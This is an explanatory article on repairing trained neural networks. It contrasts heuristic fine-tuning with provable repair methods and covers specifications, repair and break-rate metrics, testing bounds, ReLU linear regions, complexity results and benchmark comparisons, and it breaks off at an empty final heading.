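# Heuristic repair of neural networks and its missing guarantees

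## What it means to repair a neural network

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it stops making specified mistakes. Engineers do this when a network, often one already in use, makes serious mistakes, such as misreading a road sign or advising an aircraft to turn towards another. They may train the network further, change a few chosen weights, or add a part that corrects the output. Most methods are heuristic, meaning that users test the repaired network but have no proof that the mistakes are fixed or that the rest of its behaviour was not damaged. A smaller group of methods offers provable repair, which includes a proof that the changed network meets a stated requirement.

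*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a typical case. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 adjustable parameters, correctly labelled 93.6% of ordinary test photographs across nine classes of object, but only 18.6% of photographs that modern classifiers commonly get wrong. It labelled one picture of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The owner of such a network would want to raise its accuracy on the difficult photographs without lowering it on the ordinary ones.

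### From weights to answers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns another list. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by constants (the weights), adds further constants (the biases), and passes each sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). A neuron is the unit that computes one such sum, and a ReLU neuron is "on" when its sum is positive. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

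Training sets a network's weights using examples with known answers and a loss function L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto et al., 2022) describes a version in which each step replaces a weight w with w − α ∂L/∂w. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

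A neural network's errors emerge from training, so a wrong answer has no obvious location inside the network. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) contrast these errors, some of which are expected, with faults in ordinary code, which programmers introduce. They use the word "fault" for convenience and leave open whether a network can really contain one.

A toy network from Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

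y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and y must lie between 0 and 2. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, the neurons output 1.7 and 0.9, so y = 2.6, which is above the allowed maximum.

### The repair problem

Repairing a neural network requires a definition of correct behaviour. For most tasks, nobody can give a complete one. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is the reason for using a neural network. But an engineer can specify particular properties, such as that a tiny change to a picture must not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network must command a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left.

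A precise requirement of this kind is called a specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses specifications that pair a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs. A network satisfies such a specification if every input that meets the first condition yields an output that meets the second. For the toy network, the input condition is the unit square and the output condition is 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. Classification requirements can be written in the same form, since "the label must be k" means that score k is at least as large as every other score, which is a few linear inequalities.

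A repair problem starts with a network f, a set X of inputs, and a set of allowed outputs for each x in X. The task is to find a network f′ such that f′(x) is allowed for every x in X and f′ otherwise behaves like f. If X is a finite list, usually of known errors, it is called the repair set, and the task is pointwise repair. If X is a region of infinitely many inputs, such as the unit square or every image between a clear photograph and its foggy version, the task is area or polytope repair. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions.

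Without the clause "otherwise behaves like f", the problem is trivial. Fu and Li's definition of area repair requires only that the new network meet the specification, whatever its structure, so a network that outputs 1 for every input would pass. (They add separate conditions on the size and spread of the change, for reasons like this.) *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a work on making networks forget chosen data, includes both requirements in the problem. The repaired network must give the right label on every buggy input, and the average difference between its labels and the old ones over the remaining data should be as small as possible. Correctness on the buggy inputs is therefore a hard constraint, while harm to everything else is minimized but has no upper limit.

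Another way to protect the rest of the network's behavior is to limit how many parameters a repair can change. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) frames repair as the yes-or-no question of whether changing at most k parameters can make the network meet its specification on all inputs in a given set. The limit is meant to keep the patch small enough that the rest of the safety case still holds. The problem is hard because it requires searching for a change to the parameters and, for each candidate change, searching for an input that violates the specification. If the changed parameters can take only finitely many values, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and the paper conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in that class.

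Sotoudeh and Thakur list four requirements for a repair algorithm, and much of the later literature measures itself against them in some form:

- Efficacy: the repaired network classifies every input in the repair set correctly.
- Generalisation: it also classifies inputs similar to those correctly.
- Locality: on dissimilar inputs it behaves as the old network did.
- Efficiency: the algorithm itself runs fast enough to be useful.

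Generalisation and locality both depend on which inputs count as similar, and "similar" has no general definition. Evaluators define it through their choice of datasets. For a network that misclassified handwritten digits in fog, Sotoudeh and Thakur used other foggy digits as the similar inputs and the same digits without fog as the dissimilar ones. They could find no common feature to generalise from in the photographs that SqueezeNet misclassified, so they did not measure generalisation there. Fu and Li use an exact definition. They count two inputs as neighbours if both lie in the same linear region, meaning that they switch the same neurons on and off, so the network applies the same linear formula to both. At (0.9, 0.9) both toy neurons are on, and throughout that region y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. This definition need not match what a person means by similar, since two photographs of the same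 snowy sign may well fall in different regions.

### Counting fixes and breakage

Papers on repair report several percentages that look similar but measure different things, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a road-sign classifier correctly classifies 9,000 of 10,000 held-out test images, which were not used in its training or repair. The engineers want to correct errors of every kind. Their repair set is 200 other images that the network misclassified in use. They also have a preservation set of 1,000 clear daylight pictures, on which the network's behaviour should not change. Because snow caused many of the known errors, they keep a separate set of 400 pictures of snow-covered signs.

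| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | share of the repair set that is now right | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Generalisation | gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set | snowy signs: from 80 to 240 right out of 400, or 40 points |
| Repair rate | share of targeted errors in held-out data that are now right | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |
| Break rate | share of previously correct inputs that are now wrong | 180 of 9,000, or 2% |
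| Negative flip rate | previously correct inputs now wrong, as a share of all test inputs | 180 of 10,000, or 1.8% |
| Drawdown | fall in accuracy on the preservation set | from 960 to 945 right out of 1,000, or 1.5 points |

The repair rate and the break rate cannot be compared directly, because the first is a percentage of the original network's errors and the second is a percentage of its correct answers. If a network starts with 9,000 right and 1,000 wrong, a repair rate of 30% and a break rate of 2% mean 300 fixes and 180 breakages. That is fewer than two fixes for every breakage, although the rates suggest fifteen, and accuracy rises only from 90% to 91.2%. The better the original network, the more misleading the two rates become. If it had started with 9,900 right and 100 wrong, the same rates would mean 30 fixes and 198 breakages, and accuracy would fall from 99% to 97.3%.

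The negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines over all test inputs, equals the break rate times the original accuracy (here 2% × 90%). The two rates are nearly equal when the original network is accurate, but the negative flip rate makes the repair of a weak network look less damaging. Drawdown is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many new errors the repair introduced. A fall from 960 to 945 correct predictions could come from 15 new errors and no fixes, or from 45 new errors and 30 fixes.

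That distinction matters to anyone who has to vouch for the network. A regression is an input that the old network handled correctly and the new one does not. Tokui and colleagues note that engineers in safety-critical work must examine and explain failures one by one, and each regression forces them to redo some of this costly work even if total accuracy has gone up. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of a doctor who is used to one diagnostic model and misses an unfamiliar kind of error in its successor.

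Papers name these measures differently, so a reader has to check the denominators. Sohn et al. divide the corrected inputs by the failing inputs they gave their method, so their "repair rate" is efficacy in the sense above. They likewise compute their break rate on correct inputs that guided the search, and a search that tries to protect certain inputs will tend to break a smaller share of those than of new ones. You et al. use held-out data instead. Their printed formula for the repair rate divides by all test inputs, but they must have divided by the errors, because they report a rate of 27.3% for one method on handwritten digits, where the original network got only 2.1% of inputs wrong.

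### What a method can promise

All these measures describe a single network after it has been repaired, whereas a guarantee covers every network that a method returns. The literature discusses six guarantees that are easily confused: the new network is correct on listed inputs; it is correct on a whole region; it is unchanged on listed inputs; it is unchanged elsewhere; the change is the smallest possible; and, when the method finds no repair, none exists.

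A repair can correct every listed error without making the network correct on the whole region. Suppose an engineer multiplies the toy network's output by 0.75. At (0.9, 0.9), the one listed error, the network now gives 1.95, which is correct. At (1, 1), it gives 2.25 instead of the original 3, which is still incorrect. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) draws its main contrast with earlier work here, because it aims for a network that always satisfies a property, while other methods correct one or several specific inputs.

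If the engineer multiplies by 2/3 instead, the largest output anywhere on the square becomes exactly 2, and the whole region is correct. But every positive output shrinks by a third, including those that were already correct, so the output at (0, 1) drops from 1 to 0.67. A guarantee of unchanged behaviour on listed inputs would prevent this only for those inputs, which in practice are a sample of data. A guarantee of unchanged behaviour elsewhere is much stronger, since it covers inputs that nobody has looked at. "Unchanged" can mean, from strictest to weakest, identical outputs, the same label, or only that no right answer has become wrong.

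Whether a repair is the smallest also depends on how the change is measured. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change to the weights of one layer, using a measure of size that the user picks. Fu and Li minimise the largest change in the network's output. A repair that is smallest by one of these measures can be far from smallest by the other.

A guarantee that no repair exists saves effort. When gradient descent fails to correct an error, the engineer learns little, because another learning rate might have worked. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm either returns a repair or establishes that none exists among changes to the single layer it was working on. In logicians' terms, a method is sound if any repair it returns meets the specification, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one of the allowed kind exists. A sound method may still return nothing, and completeness always depends on which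 changes are allowed.

Recent methods tend to offer several guarantees at once. *WARP* (2026), which repairs transformer-based text classifiers, guarantees that every error in the repair set is corrected, enforces a margin between the scores on a list of inputs to preserve, and certifies a radius around each repaired input within which the label cannot change. Correctness on the repair set follows from the stopping rule, since the algorithm ends only once every margin constraint holds. This guarantee therefore applies only to the networks that *WARP* returns, and proving that it will return one requires a separate argument.

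### Tests and proofs

Users of heuristic repair rely on tests, which can only bound the failure rate. If a repaired network has a true failure rate of p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n randomly drawn inputs without a failure. This chance equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. For large n, this value of p is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 inputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, because at any higher rate a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Drug regulators use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns against reading a clean record as proof that a drug has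 no adverse effects.

A bound of three failures in ten thousand inputs is good enough for many purposes, but it still allows 300 failures a day in a network that handles a million inputs daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs, so it does not carry over to the first week of snow or to inputs picked by an attacker. The test inputs must also have had no influence on the repair. You et al. found published evaluations that broke this condition, either by repairing the network with part of the test set or by using the test set in place of a separate validation set.

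A proof, by contrast, covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the set, whatever their distribution and whoever chooses them. Four evaluations are enough for the toy network because its output is a sum of ReLUs, which is convex, so its largest value on a square is always at a corner. The four corners give 0, 2, 1 and 3. After multiplication by 2/3 the maximum is 2, and a sum of ReLUs is never negative, so the specification holds. Real networks are not convex like this, and verification tools need much more complex methods, but they also give either a proof for every input in the set or a counterexample.

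Now suppose that the engineer stores the multiplier as 0.67. At (1, 1) the output is 2.01, which violates the specification. The failing inputs make up about 0.0037% of the square, in a sliver at that corner. A test on 10,000 random inputs would miss them about 69% of the time. A tester who found no failures could correctly report a failure rate below 0.03%, but the network would still violate its specification. A repair tool could plausibly make the same error, since *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* describes such tools as searching over continuous weights and then rounding.

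A proof covers only the inputs and the property in the specification, so it does not show that the network behaves well in general. For example, the useless network that always outputs 1 has an equally valid proof.

### How surveys sort the methods

Surveys and tool papers mostly sort repair methods by how they change the network. *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform for running different repair tools on the same model. It divides the methods into retraining or fine-tuning, modifying weights directly, and adding parts to the architecture. Fu and Li use the same three groups, and Li and colleagues use a close variant.

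You and colleagues sort repair methods by where the fault is assumed to lie. Model-level methods assume it comes from the data or the training process and adjust the whole network. Layer-level methods assume it comes from a badly learned layer or a poor structure. Neuron-level methods try to locate the neurons responsible and change their weights. Of the 36 methods they collected, 11 are model-level, 11 layer-level and 14 neuron-level. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) uses "model-level" differently, for any change to a trained model's weights, as opposed to a change in the source code that defines the model.

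The two schemes group methods differently. Song and colleagues class Apricot, a tool that shifts a network's weights towards those of helper networks trained on parts of the data, as weight modification, while You and colleagues class it as model-level. Neither scheme sorts methods by what they guarantee. Fu and Li's weight-modification group, for instance, includes both optimisation methods that cannot guarantee to remove the error and verification-based methods that can, but that Fu and Li say do not scale beyond networks of a few hundred neurons.

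## Why a small change to the weights can alter distant answers

A repair that changes a ReLU network's weights only slightly can still change many of its answers. Each neuron is on or off across whole regions of the input space, and changing a weight that feeds a neuron can affect the output wherever that neuron is on.

### Regions and their borders

The list of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off for a given input is called its activation pattern, and each linear region has its own pattern. Fu and Li's toy network has two neurons and so at most four patterns, all of which occur in the unit square. The first neuron is on where x₁ + 2x₂ > 1 and the second where 2x₁ > x₂. The two border lines cross at (0.2, 0.4) and cut the square into four regions:

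| Neurons on | Formula for y |
|---|---|
| both | 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| first only | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| second only | 2x₁ − x₂ |
| neither | 0 |

Neighbouring formulas agree along the border between them, so the output bends there but does not jump.

The border of a first-layer neuron is a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat plane) that runs across the whole input space. The neuron is on for every input on one side of the border, however far away that input lies. Borders of neurons in later layers bend where they cross earlier borders, but they too can enclose inputs that a person would consider unrelated.

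### One weight with two jobs

Sotoudeh and Thakur show what goes wrong with a network that has one input and three hidden neurons. On inputs from 0 to 2 the first neuron is off, which leaves

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(wx − 1)

with w = 1. Up to x = 1 the third neuron, ReLU(wx − 1), is off and y = −x. Beyond x = 1 it is on, and y is −1 throughout. Part of their specification requires the output at x = 1.5 to lie between −0.2 and 0, so the current value of −1 is an error.

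Suppose an engineer corrects the output at x = 1.5 by raising w to 1.6. The output becomes −1.5 + 1.4 = −0.1, as required. But the third neuron now switches on at x = 1/1.6 = 0.625 instead of at x = 1, and the outputs for other inputs change too.

| Input x | Output with w = 1 | Output with w = 1.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.55 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
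| 1.5 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The repair also changes the answer at x = 0.75, although nobody requested a change there. That input used to lie in the region where the third neuron was off, but the region's border moved past it. Some answers change more than the one at the repaired input. Beyond x = 1 the change is 0.6x, so it keeps growing with distance from the error that prompted the repair.

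The weight w sets both the formula inside a region and the position of the region's border. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling and say it makes exact repair difficult. Their remedy is a "decoupled" network, which keeps one set of weights for the borders and another for the formulas. With coupling, the output at a fixed input is only piecewise linear in w. At x = 0.75, raising w from 1 has no effect until w reaches 4/3, after which the output rises by 0.75 for each unit of w. An engineer who checked the derivative at w = 1 would find zero and could wrongly conclude that the input was safe from changes to w.

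A more careful choice of w does not help much. Any value from about 1.53 to 1.67 satisfies the requirement at 1.5, but even the smallest of these moves the border to about 0.65 and the output at 0.75 to −0.6. If an earlier repair had been made to keep the output at 0.75 below −0.7, this one would undo it. Fu and Li warn that a repair for a new error can invalidate the repair of an old one.

### Why the size of the change is a poor guide

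The engineer could instead change the weight that carries the third neuron's output to y. Raising it from 1 to 2.6 gives −1.5 + 2.6 × 0.5 = −0.2 at x = 1.5, which is just inside the allowed range. The border stays at 1, and no input below 1 is affected. Yet this weight has moved by 1.6, three times as far as the 0.53 that w needs. Judged by the size of the weight change, w is clearly the better choice, although it disturbs more inputs. (At x = 2 the ranking is the other way round: the output moves by 1.6 under the output-weight repair and by about 1.07 under the smallest change to w.)

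Limiting a repair to a few weights or one layer has the same weakness because, as Fu and Li put it, the limit constrains the structure of the change but not the mapping from inputs to outputs.

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, measured how much damage a provably smallest change can do. They used a small digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy on ordinary digits. It had also been trained to give deliberately odd labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, that let an owner recognise a stolen copy. For each watermark, they found the smallest change to the output layer that altered its label, then measured accuracy on ordinary digits again.

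Minimizing the largest change to any one weight moved nearly all of the layer's 1,500 weights a little in the plotted case. Altering a single answer this way lowered accuracy by ten points on average, to 87%. Minimizing the total change instead altered only one weight for the same watermark, but by a large amount. Average accuracy was higher under this measure, at 94%, but fell to 56% in the worst case. The network had been trained to retain the labels of the images in this experiment, so ordinary errors may be easier to correct. Still, the changes were minimal by construction, and they made other answers wrong.

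A small change to the weights can also alter many answers without significantly lowering test accuracy. In one of their runs, a change meant to relabel five of the 100 watermarks relabeled 80 of them, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

Large language models provide more extreme examples. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set individual weights to zero and tested the models on four-choice science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. Zeroing one particular weight out of about seven billion in Mistral-7B cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 25.6%. In five other models, zeroing two weights of the greatest magnitude had no measurable effect. Magnitude did not identify the critical weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were harmless to remove, although they were bigger than the largest in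 OLMo-1B, which collapsed when two weights were zeroed.

Their training experiments support the same conclusion. When they trained only 100 of the most prominent weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. From the same starting point, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. LoRA, a method that makes small coordinated changes to every weight in selected matrices, raised it to 66.9%. Changing the fewest weights therefore did the most damage. This doesn't show that small changes are generally worse than large ones, but an engineer can't tell much about the effect on the answers from only the number of weights changed or how far they moved.

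### A bound on the damage, and why it is loose

The size of a weight change does put some limit on the change in output. The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose a repair adds a matrix U to the weights of layer j and leaves the other layers alone. If h is the vector that enters layer j for a given input, that layer's sums move by at most ‖U‖ |h|, where |h| is the length of h. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and each later layer stretches the difference by at most its own norm. Hence

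change in output ≤ ‖U‖ × |h| × (product of the norms of all later layers).

For the repair that set w to 1.6, ‖U‖ is 0.6, h is x, and the output weights −1 and 1 have norm √2, so the bound is about 0.85x. At x = 2, the bound is 1.70 and the true change is 1.2. At x = 0.5, the true change is zero because the third neuron is off, but the bound is 0.42 because its calculation doesn't account for that.

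Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a version for changes to all layers at once, as a step towards explaining why trained networks do well on new data. For a network with d layers and no biases, inputs of length at most B, and changes Uᵢ no larger than 1/d of each layer's norm, the output moves by at most

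e B (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e ≈ 2.718 allows for the way changes in successive layers compound.

With a tight bound of this kind, one calculation would show that a repair preserves the labels of many untested inputs. If no score can move by more than c, the gap between two scores can change by at most 2c, so every input whose top score leads by more than 2c must keep its label.

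In deep networks the product of norms makes the bound far too large. Fifty layers that can each double a vector's length give a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, but the real stretch is usually much smaller. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that this is mainly because each layer stretches vectors most in a single direction, and the directions of successive layers need not line up. For example, if one layer doubles widths and halves heights, and the next halves widths and doubles heights, the product of their norms is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product bound would hold for any activation function that does not increase distances, so it does not use the specific behaviour of ReLU.

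Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how fast a network's output changes as its input changes and compared the steepest slopes they found with an upper bound. The simplest such bound is the same product of layer norms. For a tiny classifier with two inputs, the bound was 389, and the steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the bound exceeded the steepest slope they found on 200,000 photographs by about 40 orders of magnitude. The measured slopes are probably much closer to the true maximum, since deliberately difficult blends of images less than doubled them in a similar network, but they cannot support a guarantee because they come from samples. For vision transformers, they report that no such upper bound exists, because the attention layers multiply parts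 of the input together. Tighter bounds than the product are possible, but computing the exact maximum slope is NP-hard.

### How hard exact repair is

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given a suitable hint. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A quick method for solving one of them would give a quick method for solving them all, and nobody has found one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

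Repair is easy by this standard when only a linear output layer may change. For each input in the repair set, the values entering that layer are fixed, so every output is a linear function of the unknown weights. In the one-input example, if the two output weights are a and b, the requirement at x = 1.5 is −0.2 ≤ 1.5a + 0.5b ≤ 0. Minimising the change under such constraints is a linear program. Goldberger and colleagues used one only to minimise the largest single change, and thought the absolute values in the total change ruled it out. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that a linear program can handle these absolute values with a few auxiliary variables.

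Changing the weights of an inner layer may switch neurons on or off, and the constraints are linear only once those states are fixed. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) therefore writes single-layer repair as a mixed-integer program, with extra variables that record whether each ReLU is on for each input. With 200 inputs in the repair set and 100 neurons that might switch, there would be 20,000 such variables. If the repair can change several layers, unknown weights multiply one another, and the problem is nonlinear even when the states are fixed.

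Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing a single layer is NP-hard, and the case of one faulty input shows why. If the engineer can change all the weights of an inner layer, and the layer's input is not all zeros, the engineer can make that layer output any non-negative values for the faulty input. A repair then exists exactly when some such values would make the remaining layers produce an allowed output. Finding those values means searching for an input to the rest of the network, as verification does. Goldberger and colleagues use this connection to find repairs with a verification tool.

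*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, whether any permitted input produces an output that meets the output condition. To look for a violation, a verifier uses an output condition that describes the forbidden outputs.

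An earlier proof that the problem is in NP used the violating input as the hint, but did not show that such an input can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is known, the network is a single linear formula, and a linear program can quickly find an input that fits. The hardness proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a ReLU can compute "or". A network built from such parts can check whether an assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, and finding a satisfying assignment is NP-complete. The search remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

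Showing that no violation exists is the complement of finding one, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* accordingly lists several properties that must hold for all inputs as co-NP-complete. For repair over all inputs, it gives only upper bounds on the difficulty. Such repair is also at least as hard as verification, because when no parameters may be changed, the problem reduces to checking whether the network already meets its specification.

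### What worst-case results leave open

These theorems show that no method can solve every case quickly unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. The cases engineers meet may still not be hard. The networks in the hardness proofs encode logic puzzles, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything like them.

Some restrictions make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because this limits the number of patterns to try. Having few inputs also helps. A hundred first-layer neurons can cut a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions, but with ten inputs the maximum is about 19 trillion. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, as the input dimension grows, no algorithm can do much better in the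 worst case than enumerating the possibilities. Doing much better would require very specific assumptions that keep the number of regions small.

Experiments show how verification tools perform on realistic networks, and an annual competition compares the tools on standard hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the next edition, which again compared the tools' speed and scalability, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Practical cases can be hard. When Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an aircraft collision-avoidance network for a whole range of inputs, they gave up after several days, with the verifier still running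 on the third modified version.

*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites Blum and Rivest's result that training is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. Later work extended the hardness to ReLU networks. Yet, as Neyshabur and colleagues observe, simple gradient methods routinely reduce the training error of far larger networks. These methods may well also find a repair quickly when an exact algorithm would run for days.

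## Repair by further training

Engineers usually try to repair a network by training it more. They can add the errors to the original training data and train from scratch, which is called retraining, or continue training the existing network on the errors alone, which is called fine-tuning. Both methods use gradient descent. Most refinements keep gradient descent but change the data or the loss function, or add a second network.

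### Retraining, fine-tuning and forgetting

Retraining is slow and not always possible. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that even SqueezeNet takes days or weeks to train, and that its owner may have lost the original data or had to delete it under privacy rules. Retraining can also change the network's behaviour on any input, and so introduce new errors. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* adds that a newly trained network is not guaranteed to be safe.

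Fine-tuning takes much less computation and needs only the examples the network got wrong, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old examples as it learns new ones. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) measured how much one correction can affect a network's overall accuracy. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which had a 6.3% test error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked one test image, gave it a random label, and ran gradient descent until the network output that label. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time starting from the original weights. On average, changing a single answer changed the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points.

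The result depended heavily on the training method and the choice of layers. RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each weight, reduced the average shift to 1.77 points. Adam, another variant, raised it to 19.4. Changing only the earliest block of layers caused a drop of about 18 points with plain gradient descent and 23 with RMSProp. Most of the damage was to images of the same class as the edited one. Most of the random labels were wrong, so correcting a genuine mistake may well do less harm.

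### How the average hides individual answers

The loss that gradient descent lowers is an average over n training examples:

L(w) = (ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)) / n

For classifiers, the loss on example i is usually ℓᵢ = −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Each step changes the weights by −α∇L, where α is the learning rate and ∇L lists the derivatives of L with respect to the weights. If the step is small, the loss on example j changes by about

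−α ∇ℓⱼ · ∇L.

A training step that lowers the average loss also lowers the loss on example j when it points broadly the same way as the step that would help example j. When the two directions conflict, the loss on example j rises.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on each of ten pictures. All ten answers are right, and the average loss is 0.51. After further training, nine of the probabilities have risen to 0.9 and one has fallen to 0.3. The average loss has dropped to 0.22, but one answer is now wrong.

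A low enough average loss would rule this out. Losses cannot be negative, so if the average is below (ln 2)/n, every pᵢ is above one half and every answer on the list is right. With 50,000 training images, that threshold is about 0.000014. Meeting it would still not guarantee correct answers on images outside the training set.

Fine-tuning on errors alone minimizes a sum of losses over only those errors. The sum omits the loss on an ordinary photograph, so no term in the gradient counteracts a step that makes the network's answer for that photograph worse.

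Fine-tuning can break correct answers even inside the repair set. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned an aircraft collision-avoidance network on points sampled from ten flat slices of its input space. The original network got three of these points wrong. After 1,000 passes through the data, which took 78 minutes, the fine-tuned network got 181 wrong. It corrected all but 216 of 5,466 similar violations outside the repair set, but broke 650 of 5,466 answers that had been right.

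### The foggy digits

Sotoudeh and Thakur's most detailed comparison of fine-tuning with provable repair uses handwritten digits with artificial fog added. Their three-layer classifier got 96.5% of 10,000 clean test digits right, but only 19.5% of the foggy versions.

The repair set consisted of lines, each running from a clean picture to its foggy version through every density of fog in between, and the network had to label every point on each line correctly. The provable method reduces each line to a finite list of key points, and the totals ranged from 1,730 points for 10 lines to 16,024 for 100. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines, and adjusted all the weights until the network classified every sampled point correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it at two learning rates, 0.05 and 0.01, and chose the other settings in a small manual search. They ran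 provable repair on the second and third layers separately.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the drawdown on clean digits and the second is the gain in accuracy on foggy test digits, both in percentage points.

| Lines | Provable repair, layer 2 | Provable repair, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
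| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 (diverged) | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

Fine-tuning failed at the higher learning rate. With 10 lines, it lowered clean accuracy by 56.0 points and barely improved accuracy in fog. With 50 lines, it diverged, and after 1,000 passes and half an hour the network had 11.3% accuracy on both clean and foggy digits, about what it would score by labeling every picture "1".

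The results were different at the lower rate. With 10 lines, fine-tuning was worse than provable repair on both measures. With 25 or more lines, it improved accuracy on foggy digits more than either provable repair did, and it lost less accuracy on clean digits than the repair of layer 3. With 100 lines, the fine-tuned network classified 79.5% of foggy digits and 93.3% of clean ones correctly, compared with 62.4% and 94.1% for the repair of layer 2. Someone who cared only about accuracy on a mix of foggy and clean digits would choose the fine-tuned network. It also took 1.6 seconds to produce, whereas the repair of layer 2 took almost 11 minutes.

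Sotoudeh and Thakur correctly conclude that fine-tuning is extremely sensitive to its settings, but an engineer with a few hundred spare clean and foggy digits could have rejected the rate of 0.05 within seconds. This sensitivity is a bigger problem when labelled data are too scarce for such a check, which is common when errors are rare. The choice of layer also matters in provable repair, although the worst choice here lost only 5.9 points.

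Apart from these scores, the methods differ in what they guarantee. The provable repairs were correct at every point on every line, while the fine-tuned networks are known to be correct only at the sampled points.

### Submodels as a guide

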